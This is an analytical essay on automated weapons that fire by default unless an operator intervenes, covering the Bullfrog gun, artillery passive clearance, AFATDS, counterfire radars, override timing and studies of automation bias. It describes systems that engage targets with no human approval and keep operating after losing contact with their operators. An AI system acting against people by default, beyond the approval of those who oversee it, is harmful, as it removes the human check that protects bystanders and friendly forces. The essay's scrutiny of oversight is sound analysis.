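Cheap attack drones have created demand for automated guns that soldiers can mount on small vehicles. The US Marine Corps selected one, Bullfrog, in July 2026. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, calls it an "autonomous weapon system", but published accounts differ on whether it fires by default or only with an operator's approval.

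Bullfrog turns an ordinary machine gun into a robotic one. According to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026), it detects and tracks drones and aims the gun automatically. The Marines will add it to L-MADIS, an air defence system that Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a pair of all-terrain vehicles, one for command and the other carrying electronic warfare equipment. Their agreement covers a prototype, so how they use the gun may change.

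Mathews (2025) wrote in Fortune that Bullfrog's software identifies and aims at drones "so a human can shoot them". By that account, Bullfrog automates every step before the shot but leaves the firing to a human.

Two other sources suggest that Bullfrog fires unless an operator stops it. Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls it "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop". JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites Bullfrog as hardware that meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. This commentary is weak evidence because it describes only detecting, tracking and aiming, and the definition also requires the weapon to engage.

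Sengupta's description is harder to dismiss, but it may refer to what the gun can do rather than how crews use it. The company did not say who fires the gun when it announced the Marine Corps deal. Mathews describes a person firing, but wrote more than a year before that deal, so it is unclear whether Marines will use Bullfrog in approval mode or default-on mode.

Waiting for an operator's approval to fire seems practical against a single drone. Military Times gives the machine-gun version a maximum effective range of nearly half a mile, or about 800 m. A drone flying at an assumed 50 m/s would take 16 seconds to cover that distance, and an operator who saw it from farther away would have longer. If ten drones arrived together, the operator would have an average of 1.6 seconds for each in the same 16 seconds. The operator would have to approve firing on them as a group, let some through,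 or switch to a mode that fires unless stopped, if the gun had one.

Cost also affects the decision to fire. The company claims that Bullfrog can destroy a drone for as little as $10, while Military Times reports that some interceptors US forces have used against Iranian drones cost around $4 million each. An officer with a few very expensive missiles has a reason to hesitate before every shot. Cheap ammunition removes that reason, so restraint has to come from the rules and the operator.

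The company markets Bullfrog for use against drones, but the gun can also target people, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). Tests of altitude, speed and heading can distinguish many drones from harmless objects in the air, but not a soldier from a farmer walking along the same road. If a crew used the gun against people, it would have to rely mostly on the operator to tell targets from bystanders before approving fire.

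## How artillery requests proceed unless someone intervenes

In fire support, one unit asks for artillery, rockets, mortars, naval guns or aircraft to hit a surface target. Armies had a way to let these requests proceed by default long before software could manage them. A headquarters listens on the radio as a request goes to the guns, and speaks up only to stop it. Software now does much of the checking, and radars can generate some of the requests.

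### One request, from observer to gun

Suppose an observer with a US Marine infantry company sees an enemy mortar crew setting up beside a wood. The observer works out where the mortar is and radios a call for fire, giving the location, describing the target and requesting a type of fire. Marines at the fire direction centre, the artillery's control post, use the location to determine the direction, elevation, propellant charge and fuze setting. The gun crews load, aim and fire.

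An artillery request can contain errors from the start. FM 6-30, an archived US Army manual on observed fire, expects observers to know their own position to within 100 m, and they normally read a target's position off the map to the nearest 100 m. Judging distance by eye is less reliable, because objects seem closer in bright light and farther in fog.

While the guns prepare, the infantry battalion's fire support coordination centre reviews the same request. Its staff may know things the observer doesn't, such as where the next company has sent a patrol, when aircraft will cross the area, and which places are on a no-strike list. They also have to consider the type of ammunition. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Coordination in the Ground Combat Element* (2018), even a shell that only lights up the ground needs coordination, because it can reveal another unit's position and its empty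 casing can injure people when it falls.

The staff can catch a request that would hit a patrol marked on their map, but they may not catch a mistake in the coordinates. If the observer sends grid 132 456 instead of 123 456, the shells will land 900 m east of the mortar. If nothing is marked there, the staff can't tell from the map that the request is wrong.

### Silence as consent

Marine Corps doctrine offers two ways to route a request. In centralised routing, the request goes first to the coordination centre, which passes it to the guns if it approves. In decentralised routing, the request goes straight to the guns, and the centre examines it while they prepare.

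There are also two ways to clear a request. Under positive clearance, a form of approval mode, gun crews wait for the centre to clear or deny the mission. Under passive clearance, which the manual calls "silence is consent", they assume they may fire unless the centre denies the mission. This is default-on mode with people in place of software. It resembles the Navy's command by negation, except that it starts with an observer requesting help rather than a commander announcing a plan.

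Passive clearance works only with decentralised routing. In centralised routing, the guns receive a request only when the centre forwards it, so the mission can't go ahead if the centre stays silent.

The wording dates from November 28, 2001. The Marine Corps renumbered the manual in 2016 and made its language gender-neutral in April 2018, but left the rest unchanged. This is an archived public edition, and units may now follow newer rules.

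The Army's FM 6-30 describes a digital relay that works more like centralised routing. Observers send their calls for fire to the company's fire support team, which can review, change or forward them. In this arrangement, a request that the team doesn't forward never reaches the guns.

This example shows how much time each arrangement saves, assuming the guns need three minutes to prepare and messages are instant.

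| Arrangement | Guns fire after, if the check takes 2 minutes | Guns fire after, if the check takes 4 minutes | If the centre never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised routing, positive clearance | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | No fire |
| Decentralised routing, positive clearance | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | No fire |
| Decentralised routing, passive clearance | 3 minutes | 3 minutes, before the check is finished | Guns fire |

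Most of the time saved comes from checking the request while the guns are being prepared. Passive clearance saves no further time if the check takes two minutes, and saves one more minute if it takes four, but only because the guns fire before the check is finished. The coordinator therefore has about as long to veto a request as the guns take to prepare, however complicated the request is.

Passive clearance also reduces radio traffic, which matters when many observers share a channel, and lets the guns support troops under attack even if the coordination centre has lost contact. The main drawback, which the Marine Corps acknowledges, is that the guns may fire a mission that nobody has coordinated.

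The manual advises coordinators to acknowledge every request, even when they have no objection, because a silent coordinator may have a broken radio. An acknowledgement shows the gunners that someone is listening, but not that the coordinator has finished checking the request. The passive clearance rule does not require gunners to hold fire when they hear no acknowledgement, though the advice would protect more people if it did.

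Positive clearance can also fail over the radio, because a crew might mishear a denial as permission. The manual presents its sample messages, "Artillery on grid 123 456 cleared" and "denied clearance on grid 123 456", as unmistakably different, although both contain a form of the word "clear".

### What has to happen beforehand

Passive clearance is safest when commanders have already settled most likely conflicts. The simplest way to do this is to draw boundaries on the map, so that a battalion can usually check requests for targets inside its own area. Without boundaries, a higher headquarters has to coordinate many more requests, which takes longer.

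A unit that wants to fire into a neighbour's area needs the neighbour's approval. The two can arrange this before the fighting starts, which the Marine Corps notes may make passive clearance possible. The neighbour must then report any change that could cancel the approval. If it moves a patrol into the area and forgets to report the move, the firing unit is relying on silence from both the neighbour and the coordination centre.

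### How AFATDS checks a mission

The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) is the software that US forces use to plan and direct fire support. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, says that its development dates to the early 1980s and that it was first fielded in 1996. Army units use it at every level from platoon to corps.

Before a battle, operators enter the commander's guidance, such as which targets matter most and which units should save ammunition. They also enter coordination measures, which are lines and areas on the map that permit fire, restrict it or require another unit's agreement. According to *AFATDS* (Boutelle and Filak, 1996), the software uses this information when a request arrives. It moves important targets ahead of less important ones that came in earlier, and checks the mission against the guidance and coordination measures.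 It then compares the available weapons and ammunition and generates an order to fire for the unit it selects.

*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) gives an example of a mission that fails one of these checks. An intelligence system reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile to an Army corps headquarters. AFATDS finds the target on the commander's priority list and pairs it with a weapon. But the Army's own missile would cross an air corridor that an Army liaison team at the joint air operations centre had entered into the system earlier.

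The mission then goes through these steps:

1. An amber warning appears in the corps operator's intervention window, meaning that someone has to coordinate the mission.
2. The operator accepts the mission, and AFATDS sends a message to the liaison team.
3. The target appears on the team's display with a handshake icon.
4. A team member opens the icon and approves or denies the request.
5. If the team approves, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

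The "intervention window" is a box on a screen, unlike the veto window, which is a period of time. The mission in this example is also in approval mode, because it does not proceed unless both operators act.

Hughes adds that an "optimum system" would need no action from the corps operator. It seems the liaison team would still make its decision in that version, which would make sense because the team is in contact with the people directing the aircraft. The corps operator sees the same warning but may have no extra information for judging it.

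### Which missions need no operator action

According to Boutelle and Filak, operators can specify the points and conditions at which AFATDS must wait for a human decision. A commander can use these settings to require their own approval for every mission, or to let AFATDS forward missions that meet certain criteria "without human intervention".

For example, a commander could let AFATDS forward mortar missions if the target is on the priority list and inside the battalion's own area, and the mission conflicts with no coordination measure. The same commander could require a person to approve every rocket mission. The software would then forward a qualifying mortar mission without any action by an operator, but hold a rocket mission for approval even if it found no problems.

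The operator could still veto the mortar mission if it appeared on a screen in time, but would learn of it only afterwards if AFATDS sent it straight to the guns.

Automatic checks can make this safer than relying on a busy officer with a paper map. AFATDS can compare every request with every boundary and corridor in its database, but it cannot account for anything that nobody has entered, such as an air corridor that opened ten minutes ago or a village that has not been marked as restricted. A mission with no amber warning may therefore still be unsafe to fire.

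The software also leaves less time for a veto. Boutelle and Filak report tests in which AFATDS processed missions in 10 to 50 percent of the time that Army training standards allow. If that applied to the three minutes in the earlier example, the guns would be ready in 18 to 90 seconds. A coordinator who needed two minutes to check with an aircraft controller would be too late to stop the mission under passive clearance, whereas under positive clearance the guns would wait for the coordinator's approval.

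Both accounts date from around the system's introduction and describe what it was meant to do. Boutelle managed the Army's programme and Filak worked for a computer contractor, so they had reason to present it favourably. They don't report how often units let missions through automatically. The Army is developing a replacement, the Artillery Execution Suite. *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* describes a May 2025 event at which the new software sent a mission to a HIMARS rocket launcher, which carried out a dry run.

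### Requests from counterfire radars

Counterfire is fire at enemy guns or launchers that have just fired. It often begins with a radar instead of an observer. The radar tracks part of a shell's path, then calculates where the shell came from and where it will land.

Commanders can draw a protected area, called a critical friendly zone, around a headquarters, a troop position or anything else whose loss would endanger the mission. If the radar predicts that a shell will land in the zone, it automatically generates a top-priority call for fire against the place the shell came from, and it can do so while the shell is still in the air.

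A call-for-fire zone covers ground from which the enemy is likely to shoot, and a shell fired from it generates a request with the next-highest priority. A shell fired from an artillery target intelligence zone generates only a report. A censor zone stops the radar from reporting weapons inside it, so commanders can put one around their own guns. These zones need updating as units move. If a friendly battery moves into an old call-for-fire zone and starts shooting, the radar could generate a request to shell it.

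After the radar automatically generates a request, people or AFATDS still have to check the mission, choose a weapon and clear the mission, and on most guns a crew has to load and fire. Each step can have its own default, so a headquarters might accept requests from the radar automatically but require positive clearance before the guns fire.

A commander could also make nearly every step automatic. The radar would generate the request, AFATDS would find no conflict and forward it, and the coordination centre would approve it by staying silent, under passive clearance. The gun crew would be the first people to act on the mission. They would have a direction, an elevation and a fuze setting, but they probably would not see the target or know who was near it, so they could not judge whether to fire. Each of these settings exists, but the published descriptions of AFATDS do not show that units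 routinely combine them this way.

### Why surface targets are different

A ship's defences shoot at the object about to hit the ship, whereas counterfire targets the place a weapon fired from. Even a perfect radar calculation of that place cannot show what is there now.

Suppose the radar sends its request 10 seconds after an enemy rocket launcher fires. The guns fire two minutes after the request, and their shells fly for 40 seconds, so they land 170 seconds after the enemy fired. If the launcher drives away two minutes after firing, at 10 m/s, it will be 500 m from the impact point when the shells land. To hit it before it leaves, the guns would have to fire within 70 seconds of the request. This short deadline is the strongest reason to automate counterfire. However, a shell that arrives late still explodes where the launcher was, whereas an interceptor that misses usually falls into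 the sea or destroys itself.

Civilians may be at the launch point. Launch crews can fire from beside a house or a school, and a radar that tracks shells cannot detect the people inside. Checking for them requires a drone, an observer or recent intelligence. A no-strike list helps only if the building is on it. Checking for civilians is harder than identifying an aircraft by its speed and altitude, because a shell's path can show where it was fired from but gives almost no information about who else is nearby.

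Even in counterfire, waiting may let the enemy fire again or escape, though it does not make the enemy's first salvo any worse, because those shells are already in the air. The delay is a serious risk for troops under bombardment, who may reasonably want the guns to fire at once. But a crew shelling an empty field or an enemy supply dump has minutes to spare and can use them for positive clearance. Cancelling is easy until the guns fire, because loading and aiming can be reversed. Crews also have commands that halt fire between rounds, and the laws of war can require them to cancel an attack when the facts change.

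Passive clearance is easiest to justify for counterfire into an area that commanders have recently confirmed to be free of civilians and friendly troops. It is much harder to justify in a town, even if the enemy launcher is just as dangerous.

### Pressure to go faster

US Army leaders want to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. In *Army Speeds AI Warfighting Push as US Troops are in Active Combat* (2026), Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, describes software that links reconnaissance data with fire missions and command systems. He says it allowed a division to "prosecute 15 different targets in one hour". That averages four minutes per target, enough time for a person to check each one if the targets arrive evenly. Obadal's figure doesn't show whether they did, or how long anyone spent on each decision.

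Faster systems can also leave people less familiar with the battle. Defense One (2025) reported that an Army official hoped fire control with AI would let some operations centres run with very few people. But people who have relied on AI to watch the battlefield need time to catch up before they can decide, according to the article.

Army leaders describe their goal as "human decisions at machine speed" in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. Software can collect information and prepare options at that speed, but it can help an officer understand them faster only by presenting them better.

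### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. The doctrine governs how all US forces choose what to strike, not just artillery units. The Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition is from 2018, so outsiders have to rely on Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV.

In the doctrine, "initiates" could mean that AI will nominate more targets for people to approve. That would extend a familiar practice, since counterfire radars already initiate an action when they generate a request, and people have monitored such requests for decades. The word could also mean that AI will start an attack and people will have to stop it, which would be default-on mode against surface targets. Bloomberg's quotations don't settle which meaning is intended, but one goes further than both: the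 speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds them responsible for what they attack and when. An appendix on the history of automated targeting cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. According to Bloomberg, the document acknowledges that clear ethical guidelines are needed but does not supply them.

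The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop added that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That claim is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Phalanx, unless the official did not count their older, rule-based software as AI. The claim is more plausible for artillery. But the human "in the loop" could be an officer who examined the target, a coordinator who stayed silent or a crew member who fired the gun, and only the officer has clearly made a decision about the target.

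The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood next to a naval base. Bloomberg could not establish whether the doctrine reflects lessons from that war, and its report does not attribute the strike to automation. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent such errors, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to review. This would extend AFATDS's checks to places that no military operator had entered into the system. The comparison would work best as a reason to stop a mission, not to approve one, since public maps may omit a school that exists.

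### The plan for autonomous fires

On October 1, 2026, Acting Secretary of the Army Adam Telle ordered the Army to speed up the fielding of what it calls "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028 (October 2027 to September 2028). The National Law Review describes the order as part of Project Agincourt, a wider effort that would prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare. The Army's list also includes combat vehicles, supply boats and systems for breaching obstacles.

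The published summary does not define "autonomous fires". The term could cover a launcher that drives itself to a firing position and waits for a person to approve each shot. Such a launcher would mainly reduce the danger to its crew. The term could also cover a launcher that receives a request from a radar, aims and fires unless an operator stops it, so that every step from detecting a target to striking it would proceed by default. The Army would then have to decide whether a commander could use it where civilians might be present.

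## What an override can still stop

The operator of an artillery launcher that fired by default would have several chances to stop a mission before the rockets launched, but usually none afterward. Other weapons differ mainly in when the last chance to stop them comes. An earlier override can prevent more, but the operator knows less about the target at that point.

The table lists the possible overrides in order. The times are rough estimates and exclude the time the operator needs to decide.

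| Override | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving default-on mode off | Any shot that nobody has approved | A wrong shot that an operator approves | None |
| Excluding an area or a track | Automatic fire into that area or at that track | Mistakes about anything else | Seconds to minutes to enter |
| Holding fire on one track | Further shots at that track | Harm from shots already fired | A few seconds |
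| Ceasing all fire | All further shots | Harm from shots already fired, or from attackers that now get through | About a second |
| Aborting or diverting a weapon in flight | The hit, if the order arrives in time | The launch itself, and falling debris | A few seconds |

### Before the system fires

Leaving the mode off restrains the system, but its crew can still fire. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on protecting airfields, treats self-defence as a right under all weapon control procedures. Even under "weapons hold", the strictest general order for air defence units, a crew may fire on an aircraft it believes is attacking it.

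A commander can exclude an area by setting the system not to fire there, or can reduce the risk by telling pilots how to pass safely. Some air bases have a base defence zone, which covers the reach of their short-range weapons and has set procedures for entry, exit and identification. A pilot who follows the procedures should be safe, but one returning in a damaged aircraft without a working radio may not be able to follow them. The Federal Aviation Administration has set up prohibited airspace over two US Navy submarine bases, at Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington, to reduce low flights and make intruders easier to identify.

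An exclusion on a single track is more precise but easier to lose. If a friendly helicopter flies behind a hill, the radar may drop its track and open a new one when the helicopter reappears. Unless the software links the two tracks, the exclusion applies only to the old one, and the system can fire at the helicopter.

### Orders to stop

US forces have separate orders for preventing the next shot and for stopping one already in the air. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center, which writes procedures shared by the US armed services, defines them in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025). "Abort" ends an attack before anyone releases a weapon. "Cease engagement" stops action against one target and "cease fire" stops firing generally, but both let missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to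 stop firing at a target and destroy the missiles in flight.

"Hold fire" is the only one of these orders that applies to a missile after launch, although it sounds like the mildest. Its meaning varies. In *Standard Phraseology*, an undated US Navy gunnery sheet, it tells a crew not to open fire, or to cease fire, while keeping the aiming calculation. Crews use it when they are unsure what the target is. ALSSA marks its own definition as different from NATO's. An officer who learned another meaning could stop shooting but leave an interceptor flying towards a friendly aircraft.

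Some stop orders are easier to reverse than others. In the Navy sheet, "cease fire" drops the aiming calculation, while "check fire" keeps it so that the crew can resume quickly, for example if the order to stop was a mistake.

### Why check firing cannot recall a shell

In artillery and naval gunfire, "check firing" is an order to pause immediately. According to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page from a naval gunfire simulator's manual, anyone who sees an unsafe situation can give the order, and the mission can't continue until that person cancels it. A simulator manual is weak evidence of what crews do, but the rule makes sense because the person who saw the danger is best placed to know whether it has passed.

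An override can stop the guns from firing, but it has no effect on ordinary shells already in the air. These have no engine or radio receiver, so once they leave the barrel, their path depends on their speed and direction, gravity and the air. A guided shell can steer, but an override can't affect it unless it can also receive orders.

Suppose six guns each fire every 15 seconds, and their shells take 40 seconds to land. The guns fire at 0, 15 and 30 seconds. At 31 seconds, an observer sees a family beside the target and calls "check firing". Even if all six crews stop at once, 18 shells are already in the air, and the last will land 39 seconds later. The order prevents the fourth volley, but the observer can only try to warn the family about the first three.

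A US ship uses the code word "neglect" to tell the observer that it fired its last salvo on incorrect data. The message doesn't change where the shells fall.

### The point of no return for other weapons

An operator can cut a gun's burst short but cannot stop rounds that have already left the barrel. Suppose a close-in gun is firing 75 rounds a second at an aircraft 1 km away, with shells that average 1,000 m/s. The operator recognises the aircraft as friendly and takes one second to stop the gun. In that second, 75 rounds reach the aircraft's position, and another 75 are still in flight when the gun stops. If the system fires a burst of only one second, the burst may end before the operator reacts.

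For an interceptor missile, the point of no return is the launch if nobody can contact the missile afterwards. If the crew can destroy it in flight, the point moves to shortly before the hit, which can give an operator time even when the system launches immediately. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, an interceptor launched as soon as the system had classified the track would fly for about 20 seconds before meeting the slower missile and 10 seconds before meeting the faster one. If the destruct order takes 2 seconds to work, the operator has about 18 seconds to stop the engagement with the slower missile and 8 seconds with the faster one.

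If the operator uses that time to destroy the interceptor and the track turns out to be a real missile, the ship has lost a shot and the attacker is much closer. Falling debris from the interceptor can also be a hazard.

If a missile homes on reflections from a radar at the launch site, the crew can also turn that radar off, which will probably make the missile miss. Once a missile has switched to its own radar, it no longer depends on the launch site, so the crew needs a working destruct command to stop it.

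A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Some have a wave-off function, which lets the operator break off the dive. Suppose the munition dives at 40 m/s and needs 60 m to pull away safely, and the video and the operator's command take a total of one second to travel. The point of no return is then 100 m from the target, 2.5 seconds before impact. An operator who takes a second to react must see the reason to stop at least 3.5 seconds before impact.

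After a wave-off, the munition can circle again until its battery or fuel runs out. Some models cannot land safely, so the operator may lose the munition even after sparing the target.

The philosophical study *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) considers a weapon that could abort or change course by itself if a child walked into the target building after launch. Devitt thinks preventing the harm "seems just", but questions whether people would still have meaningful control. An automatic abort could act in the last two seconds, when it is too late for the operator to intervene, but an enemy might learn to trigger it. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy feeds a tank crew a false report of civilians near a building to stop the crew from firing.

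### Three meanings of reversible

People use "reversible" in three senses that can easily be confused:

- **The step can be undone.** A crew can turn a gun away from an aircraft or stand down a launcher.
- **The weapon can be recalled.** An operator can wave off a loitering munition or destroy an interceptor before it hits.
- **The damage can be repaired.** An army can pay for a civilian drone that it shot down by mistake, but nothing can reverse a death.

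A response can be reversible in one sense and not in another. An operator can switch off a jammer in a moment, but if the jamming has already made an aircraft crash, the damage is permanent. A gun's shells cannot be recalled, but if they hit an empty drone, money may cover most of the loss. For an override, it matters most whether the response can be switched off or recalled, because that determines whether the operator can prevent the harm. Whether the damage can be repaired or compensated determines how serious it is if the operator acts too late.

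### Starting with steps that can be undone

While an operator is still deciding whether to shoot, a system can save time by starting the steps that are easy to undo. For example, US air defence units given the order "cover" assign a weapon or otherwise prepare to engage a track if necessary. A pilot attacking a ground target who is told "continue dry" may fly the approach but may not drop a weapon.

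Aiming alone can provoke a response, because many military aircraft carry receivers that detect when a radar is tracking them. ALSSA has code words for reporting that a ground-based threat is tracking the aircraft and that the pilot is manoeuvring defensively against a radar. The pilot cannot tell from the signal whether the people below intend to fire. Some pilots may attack the radar, and others may dive or turn away, which the system could classify as hostile. This can also happen between friendly forces, and pilots have a separate phrase, "buddy spike", for a friendly radar locking on to them.

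Jamming and decoys can defeat some missiles without firing anything at them. An operator can usually stop jamming with one command, but the jamming may interfere with friendly radios and reveal the ship's position. Flares and clouds of metal strips are single-use. An aircraft can reel in a towed decoy unless the cable has been cut. If a ship uses these measures first and waits to see whether they worked, it may lose the chance to intercept the missile. It can avoid the delay by preparing an interceptor at the same time.

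A recoverable interceptor lets an operator postpone the decision to attack until after launch. Anduril's Roadrunner, announced in 2023, is a small jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically. Anduril says it can return and land if the operator decides not to attack, then refuel and fly again.

Suppose an interceptor of this kind and a cruise missile both fly at 250 m/s, and the radar detects the missile 20 km away. If the interceptor launches immediately, it meets the missile after 40 seconds, 10 km from the base, and the operator can use most of that time to check the track. If the operator instead spends 40 seconds checking the track before launch, the interceptor meets the missile 5 km from the base. The system could therefore launch by default and still require approval for the attack, since the launch is easier to reverse than the hit.

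An interceptor that takes off unnecessarily still uses fuel, needs maintenance and may be unavailable when the next target appears. It also adds an armed aircraft to airspace where friendly pilots may be flying. An opponent watching the launch cannot easily tell that the interceptor may turn back, and may respond as if the base had already fired.

### Why an override can fail

An operator may send the right order before the point of no return and still fail to stop the weapon, because a slow or jammed radio link can delay the order until after that point. Hall (2017), who worked on autonomy for the US Joint Staff, also warns in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that a cyberattack could disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it.

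False orders to stop are another danger. US forces have a code word, "gingerbread", for suspected imitation of a voice on the radio, and can demand a coded reply to confirm who is speaking. Checking every order to stop takes some of the time in which the order could still work, but if a crew obeys every order without checking, an enemy who gets onto the radio can switch off the defence.

If the only control stops everything, as the Aegis key does, an operator who suspects that one of six tracks is a friendly fighter has a strong reason to hesitate when the other five are incoming missiles. A control for individual tracks avoids this problem, but finding the right track takes longer, so a crew may need both.

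The display can also mislead the operator. In the gunfire simulator, the box for check firing has three states: a block means no setting, a tick orders check firing, and an empty box cancels that order. A user could easily take the empty box to mean that nobody had given an order. The simulator is for training, and nothing indicates that a real weapon has the same display, but similar confusion about the mode would be dangerous because an operator who thinks a default-on system is in approval mode will do nothing and expect it to wait.

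Finally, the operator needs to know that the override worked. Under the Navy's gunnery instructions, crews repeat orders word for word, which confirms that they heard them, and after "cease fire" they also report whether a round is still in the barrel. A button that lights up when pressed may confirm only that the console registered the press. Without a report from the launcher, the operator may turn to another track while the first engagement continues, or press again, which could undo the first press if the same button starts and stops fire.

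### What the weapon does when the link is lost

A gun on a ship can be wired to the operator's console, but a drone or a remote launcher often depends on radio, and interruptions are a normal part of operations. US forces call a lost video link "hollow", and crews can warn one another how many minutes they expect terrain or manoeuvring to interrupt the link. Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon does when it can no longer receive an override.

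If a weapon holds fire when it loses its link to the operator, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, which mainly endangers the people the weapon is supposed to protect. Even a brief interruption matters against a fast attack, since a missile flying at 900 m/s covers 9 km in 10 seconds. If the weapon keeps engaging targets without the link, it may stop the attack, but nobody can correct a misidentified track, so the danger is mainly to anyone it has mistaken for an enemy.

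Hall expects unreliable communications to increase the need for autonomy, and describes systems that act more or less independently as they lose and regain contact. He also wants safeguards against civilian casualties, attacks on friendly forces and unintended escalation. A weapon that keeps operating without contact needs those safeguards on board, because its operator can no longer provide them.

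The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons included a partial rule for such cases. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the rule as requiring a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended to request further input or end the engagement. Without a link it cannot request input, so it should end the engagement. But the weapon has to detect that something is wrong, and if it has misidentified an airliner as a missile, it may calculate that the engagement is going as planned.

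A design between these two might finish an engagement that the operator had already reviewed but start no new ones. This preserves some of the defence, although the operator's judgment may become outdated while the link is down. A mobile weapon can also withdraw. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally checks its targets against its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If lost contact leaves it with only its own sensors, it may no longer have enough evidence to attack. A gun defending a base cannot withdraw without exposing the base.

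A backup operator can reduce the need for these rules. In air attacks on surface targets, US forces can appoint a "goalie", a second platform that takes over guiding a weapon if the first one's guidance fails after release. An override could have a similar backup if the second operator had a separate link and could see the same target. Without a view of the target, the second operator could stop the weapon but might not know that it was about to make a mistake.

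## How well people supervise a system that acts by default

Even a working override is useless if the operator doesn't notice a reason to use it. In default-on mode, nothing prompts the operator, who has to spot the one mistake among many correct planned engagements.

### Why watching is harder than deciding

Mistaken engagements are rare. If a system engages one track a week and one engagement in 100 is a mistake, its crew will face one about every two years. Many operators will finish a posting without seeing one, and the rest will have seconds to recognise their first. Hawley recounts an email in which a US Army general described the watch as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

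An operator can't make up for a lapse in attention by concentrating at the last moment, because judging whether to stop the system depends on what the operator already knows. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness and divide it into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In the earlier example, an operator who had followed the day's flights could do all three for the friendly fighter that the system classed as hostile. Hawley thinks people are so poor at staying alert and maintaining this awareness that it is often unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

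Disagreeing with the system is also harder in default-on mode, because an operator with doubts has to act quickly to stop a system that has nearly always been right, and stopping it may cause a disaster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An operator who judges this way has a reason to let the system proceed.

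Kahn and her co-authors also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Supervisors may therefore become less likely to catch a system's remaining mistakes as engineers remove the others.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a philosophical analysis of human involvement in AI systems, describes the supervisor's contribution as purely corrective. If nobody has to confirm the action, a person who watches closely and chooses not to intervene does not causally affect the outcome. A test that contains only correct engagements therefore can't show whether someone supervises well, because the score would be the same with no supervisor present.

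### Two opposite mistakes

An operator can err by letting a mistaken engagement go ahead or by stopping a correct one. Operators who become quicker to intervene will usually let fewer mistaken engagements go ahead but stop more correct ones. If a system plans 1,000 engagements and 10 of them are mistaken, for example, the operator has 10 opportunities to make the first error and 990 to make the second.

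| Operator | Mistaken engagements stopped (of 10) | Correct engagements stopped (of 990) | Share of vetoes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | No vetoes |
| Intervenes rarely | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Intervenes readily | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a supervisor, because the operator who never intervenes has the highest accuracy in the table, at 99%. An operator who intervenes readily catches almost every mistake, but only one in twelve of those vetoes is right, and the others let 99 real attackers get closer to their targets. An operator who received feedback after each veto would soon learn to hold back.

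Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad guidance. This division fits approval mode, where an operator must act to follow a recommendation, but it fits default-on mode less well, because an operator can follow a bad recommendation by doing nothing.

### A test with a working veto

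Many experiments on automation bias give people advice and record whether they follow it. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell instead tested a simulated weapon that fired unless its operator stopped it. Their twelve participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel, and each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences.

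The researchers put three people in each of four groups:

- The manual group read the attack schedule in a table and ordered each drone to arm and fire.
- The timeline group also gave these orders, but saw the schedule as a coloured chart.
- The advice group had the chart, warnings about busy periods and suggestions for moving deadlines.
- The veto group had the chart, and the drones armed and fired by themselves when they were at the assigned target at the assigned time. A box on the screen gave the participant up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

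Participants trained for 90 to 120 minutes, then completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and the other with 13. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list. A participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy a target that commanders wanted to spare.

Participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busy session and one in the quieter session. The veto group and the manual group made more of these errors than the other two, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each group had three people, so one inattentive participant could change the ranking.

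Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group became complacent and didn't check the updated list before letting the computer fire. That is plausible, but it can't explain the errors in the manual group, where participants gave every order to fire themselves. They may have been too busy to remember the message.

The veto setting had advantages. The full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), gives the total time drones spent waiting for attention they needed. The total was lowest in the veto group, although two of the three comparisons with other groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The veto group also seemed to understand current events best, probably because its members had less to do. They were no better at predicting what would happen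 next, and they did not check the target list more reliably despite their spare time.

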